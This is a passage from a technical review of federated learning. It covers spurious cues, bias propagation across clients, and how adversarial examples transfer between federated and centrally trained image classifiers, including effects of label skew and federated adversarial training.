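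Searching for invariant cues can also discard useful ones. If one client photographs camels from the side and another takes close-ups of their heads, the hump helps on only the first client, although it is a good sign of a camel. *Causality Inspired Federated Learning for OOD Generalization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a global model typically keeps only the causal features common to all clients. Its method, FedUni, extracts every kind of causal feature found on any client and then discards those that are inactive in a given image. *Federated Causally Invariant Feature Learning* instead reweights examples to remove spurious correlations and keeps the invariant features.

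The same problem arises in medicine, where a hospital's identity may be linked both to its scanner and to how ill its patients are. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment that removed hospital information from the features of a pretrained pathology model. The score for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the score for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. However, the review warns that removing such information can suppress real medical differences as well as shortcuts.

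### Differences that create misleading cues

Differences between clients help when a misleading cue is associated with different classes on different clients while the real cue stays the same. They do harm when clients differ in both the appearance of their data and their mix of classes. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the example of hospital-specific markers, which models may use instead of signs of disease.

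Suppose 80% of patients at hospital A are ill and 20% at hospital B, and each hospital prints its own mark on every scan. Within a hospital the mark is constant, so it cannot separate the ill from the healthy. But local training at A raises the "ill" score for all its scans, partly through a constant added to every scan's score and partly through the weight on A's mark. If A raises both by 0.5, and B lowers the constant and the weight on its own mark by 0.5, averaging cancels the changes to the constant. Each mark's weight is changed by only one hospital, so averaging halves these changes, leaving +0.25 for A's mark and −0.25 for B's. The global model now treats A's mark as a sign of illness, and it would diagnose illness too often at a new hospital with a similar mark.

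Evidence from naturally divided data is scarce. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) trained small networks on US census data, with one client for each state and one for Puerto Rico. They compared how often the model gave a favourable prediction to men and women with the same true outcome, and took the largest difference. For income prediction, this difference averaged 0.146 when clients trained alone, 0.177 with pooled data and 0.198 with FedAvg. Clients with the most biased models strengthened the weights on the sex variable during local training, and averaging passed part of this increase on to every client. Shrinking those 104 weights (out of 1,792) to a tenth of their size cut the difference to 0.05 and lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.9%.

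FedAvg reduced bias on the other census tasks. For employment, the difference between the sexes fell from 0.092 with separate training to 0.059 with FedAvg, the same as with pooled data. On celebrity photographs that Chang and Shokri divided at random, FedAvg again increased the difference, from 0.219 to 0.264, so federated training can add bias even when clients' data do not systematically differ. If sex predicts income in the same direction in every state, comparing clients cannot identify it as a cue to avoid, and deciding to avoid it requires a judgement about fairness.

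Most of the image results come from datasets with constructed correlations. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) created Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto separate backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. An image generator produced Spawrious, and the digits have artificial colours. None of the experiments on FedDiverse, FedIIR or FedDDL compares clients whose data differ with IID clients holding the same images. The experiments show that some methods can cope with or exploit differences between clients, but they do not show that these differences make ordinary FedAvg more robust.

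Liu and colleagues tested an ATLAS codebook on real sensors in Los Angeles. They trained it on 5% of the sensors and gave it to the others, which then trained their own networks. These sensors had a root-mean-square error of 6.98, compared with 9.10 for sensors that started from a random codebook and trained alone. Sensors that had taken part in training from the start reached 6.40. If the benefit came from averaging away local biases, a codebook trained on more sensors should bring the error closer to 6.40, but the gap was still 0.58 when 90% of the sensors were used. The codebook clearly transfers, but the experiment does not show that it does so by removing spurious cues.

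## Skew and adversarial examples that carry over between models

The grass behind a cow is a misleading cue that people can see. Image classifiers also use patterns too faint for people to notice, and a slight change to those patterns can make a classifier give the wrong answer. To find such a change, researchers search for the alteration $\delta$ that most increases the loss $\ell$ of a model $f$ on an image $x$ with label $y$, without changing any pixel value by more than a small limit ε:

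$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y).$$

An adversarial example is an image that has been changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10, a common limit on the change to each pixel value is 8/255, about 3% of the value's range. Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. If a class score were a weighted sum of the image's 3,072 values, with weights of average size 0.05, changing every value by 8/255 in the worst direction would shift the score by about 4.8.

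### Why adversarial examples carry over

Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another with different weights or even a different design. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class of new images but that tiny changes can reverse. To show that such patterns exist, they altered images so that a trained model assigned each one to a different class, relabelled the images with that class, and trained new classifiers on them. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new classifiers did much better than chance on ordinary test images.

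Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so an alteration that exploits them in one model also works on others. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original model's adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that robust and non-robust features are entangled, so an alteration that looks like noise may still relate to features that people recognise.

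How often adversarial examples transfer between two models is indirect evidence of whether the models have learned similar features. But transfer depends on the whole model, including the head. If two clients have the same backbone but their heads weight its features differently, an adversarial example that fools one client's model may not fool the other's.

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested how well adversarial examples transfer between 40 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Models that clients trained alone averaged 38% accuracy on ordinary images and 33% on adversarial examples made on other clients' models. Personalised models, which clients trained partly together, scored 76% on ordinary images and 13% on adversarial ones. Their decision boundaries were also much closer together than those of the models trained alone,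 so joint training seems to have made the models more alike. However, the ordinary images came from each client's own data and the adversarial ones from other clients' data, so some errors on the adversarial images may reflect classes that the client had rarely seen.

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, found that the more two clients' class proportions differed, the more the same altered image tended to produce different losses on their models. The rank correlation was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. This fits the earlier finding that clients' circuits for the same class overlap less under skew. The paper's theorem does not explain the result because its bound, as printed, adds up the signed differences between two clients' class shares. That sum is always zero, since each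 client's shares add up to one.

### Central and federated models

These comparisons concern clients' models, but Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, compared the global model with models trained centrally on pooled data. They counted only images that both models classify correctly and whose altered versions fool the source model, the one used to make the alterations. Their transfer rate is the share of these altered versions that also fool the other model, the target. If 840 images meet the conditions and the altered versions of 604 fool the target, the rate is 71.9%.

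They divided the data among 100 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training when a model reached a set accuracy: 90% for ResNet50 and 75% for a small CNN on CIFAR-10, and 55% for ResNet50 on ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs. The table gives transfer rates in per cent, with the source model first:

| Network and dataset | Central to central | Central to federated | Federated to central | Federated to federated |
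|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 71.9 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.8 | 76.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet200 | 83.1 | 54.0 | 86.7 | 95.6 |

Adversarial examples made on a centrally trained model were less effective against federated models than against other centrally trained ones. The clients had IID data, so skew cannot explain this gap. Local training and averaging may have caused it, but so may the different optimiser settings. The central models were trained with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, while the federated models were trained without momentum and with a learning rate of 0.1.

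Transfer rates also depend strongly on direction. If they depended only on how similar the two models' features are, central-to-federated and federated-to-central transfer would be about equal. One possible explanation is that the federated model uses a subset of the central model's non-robust features. Alterations made on the federated model would then target features that both models use, while those made on the central model would partly target features that the federated model ignores. This would be consistent with the federated model having a narrower representation, but its examples might also transfer well for other reasons, such as a smoother loss surface.

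Li and colleagues also found that a higher transfer rate need not mean more similar training data. They trained source models centrally on data from different numbers of clients, then tested adversarial examples from these models on the federated ResNet50. The transfer rate was 2.5% with one client's data, 57.7% with ten clients' and 83.9% with thirty, but fell to 68.9% with all the data. They suggest that the source model's low accuracy limits transfer at first, and that the difference between central and federated training matters more once the source model is accurate.

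### Does skew lower the transfer rate?

To test the effect of skew, Li and colleagues made adversarial examples on a central model and varied how they trained the federated target. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each change and the transfer rate, with its p-value in brackets. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the transfer rate rises or falls with the change, not by how much.

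| Change in federated training | ResNet50 | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Higher α | 0.59 (0.006) | 0.07 (0.76) |
| More classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 (below 0.001) | 0.45 (0.009) |
| More classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 (below 0.001) | 0.67 (0.005) |
| More unequal client sizes | −0.44 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.84) |
| More clients | −0.63 (0.003) | −0.83 (below 0.001) |
| More clients averaged per round | −0.79 (below 0.001) | −0.83 (below 0.001) |

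For ResNet50, stronger label skew was associated with lower transfer, whether skew was measured by α or by classes per client. For the CNN, the trend was clear for classes per client but far from significant for α. The total number of clients and the number of clients averaged per round had more consistent effects than α. Both can vary without any skew, so lower transfer to a federated model does not by itself show that the data are non-IID.

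Differences in accuracy could also explain part of the trend with α. Li and colleagues say they used the same stopping rule throughout, but they do not report accuracy at each α. Reaching 90% on CIFAR-10 would be difficult under strong skew, judging by the much lower accuracies Lee and colleagues obtained in a different set-up. If the most skewed models stopped short of 90%, the trend mixes the effect of skew with that of lower accuracy. Counting only images that both models classify correctly does not fully solve this, because a less accurate model may use different features even on those images. If all the models reached 90%, the skewed ones probably needed more rounds, so training length varied with α instead.

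The paper also offers a theoretical explanation. For a small alteration, transfer depends on the cosine similarity $R$ between the two models' gradients with respect to the input. The theorem gives a lower bound on the expected value of $R$, which has the form

$$\mathbb E[R]\ge\frac{a\,(T+b)}{c+d\,\Gamma}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive and do not depend on $T$ or Γ. Γ measures heterogeneity as the lowest average loss one model can reach minus the average of the clients' own lowest losses. In the earlier example of client drift, Γ is 6, because the average loss at $w=1$ is (3 + 9)/2 and each client alone can reach zero.

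The lower bound falls as Γ rises, which Li and colleagues take as support for their measurements. But a lower bound can fall without any change in the quantity it bounds. If the guaranteed similarity dropped from 0.6 to 0.3, the actual similarity could be 0.9 in both cases. The same problem affects their comparison of the bounds for central and federated models.

The theorem also cannot be correct as stated, because its bound grows without limit as $T$ increases, while a cosine cannot exceed 1. The proof relies on an inequality that fails when the two models have the same weights. Even a corrected version would cover only a simple quadratic model with a strongly convex loss, not ResNet50.

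A second theorem explains the benefit of averaging more clients as a reduction in variance. When the outputs of $n$ independently trained models are averaged, the part of the error that comes from differences between the models falls to $1/n$ of its value for a single model. FedAvg averages weights, not outputs, so this theorem does not directly apply either.

### Lower transfer is not general robustness

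A low transfer rate from a central model shows only that alterations designed for that model often fail on another. A direct test makes the alterations on the model under test. Li and colleagues ran this test on ordinary models and on models that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns to classify altered images correctly. They compared central and federated models at similar accuracy and again after full training. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

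| ResNet50 model | Central, ordinary images | Central, altered images | Federated, ordinary images | Federated, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar accuracy | 90.2 | 0.01 | 90.3 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, full training | 95.2 | 0.40 | 92.3 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet200, similar accuracy | 55.1 | 3.7 | 55.0 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, similar accuracy | 81.2 | 23.3 | 80.1 | 36.4 |
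| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, full training | 89.5 | 46.1 | 81.1 | 39.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the standard federated model misclassified almost every image altered to fool it. It resisted about 28% of the adversarial examples transferred from a central model, but only because they were not designed for it. On ImageNet200, where alterations were held to a smaller limit of 2/255, the federated model did have an advantage.

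With adversarial training, the federated model was more robust than a central model of similar accuracy, but the fully trained central model did better on both ordinary and altered images. Stopping the central model's training early, at 81% accuracy instead of 89%, removed about half of its robustness. These tests did not measure robustness to natural shifts such as rain or a new scanner.

### Adversarial training on skewed clients

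In federated adversarial training, each client alters its own images to fool its model, then trains the model on them. Skew limits which alterations the model learns to resist. If a client has only cats and dogs, its model mostly learns to resist changes that make a cat look like a dog, and sees few cats altered to look like trucks. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) also found that stronger alterations during training increased client drift, because each client produces them with a model already biased towards its own data.

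Xiong and colleagues measured the combined effect on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used a standard form of federated adversarial training and tested it on altered images made on a client's local model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one of four ways of making the alterations, and on CIFAR-10 the other three gave broadly similar results:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary images, IID | Ordinary images, non-IID | Altered images, IID | Altered images, non-IID |
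|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 81.6 | 47.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 47.5 |
| VGG11, SVHN | 95.7 | 93.6 | 43.1 | 27.6 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 95.7 | 90.8 | 54.9 | 23.5 |

Accuracy fell much further on altered images than on ordinary ones (34 points compared with 7 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10). Skew may not account for the whole difference, because clients made three local passes per round with non-IID data and one with IID data. The paper tested α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but does not state which one these results use. Without adversarial training, accuracy on altered images was below 1% with both IID and non-IID data, so the weaker transfer between dissimilar clients gave these models no useful protection.

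Skew also affects pretrained models. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned vision transformers on IID data and on data with four levels of Dirichlet skew. As skew increased, every method they tested lost accuracy on both ordinary and altered images.

Some remedies try to compensate for the missing classes. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds the logarithm of a class's local share to that class's score during training. On a client with 90% cats and 10% dogs, this raises the cat score by 2.2 relative to the dog score, so the network must learn higher dog scores. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) gives clients some shared images of all ten CIFAR-10 classes. With one class per client, this raised accuracy from 11.0% to 67.4% on ordinary images and from 1.6% to 41.2%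 on altered ones. The benefit with two classes per client is less certain, because the paper reports two different accuracies without sharing, 57.8% and 26.7%.

*FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shares information about class names between clients. The clients train prompts for a frozen CLIP model, and no two clients have a class in common. The server combines text representations from all the clients, and each client uses them to build prompts for the image network. On ImageNet, accuracy on adversarially altered images was 28.4% with ten classes per client and 31.0% with twenty, although clients with more classes also had more images. FedAPT's lead over the best alternative was 8.8 points with ten classes per client and 0.7 with 100. The lead disappeared when every client instead had all 1,000 classes, as expected if the method works by making up for missing classes.
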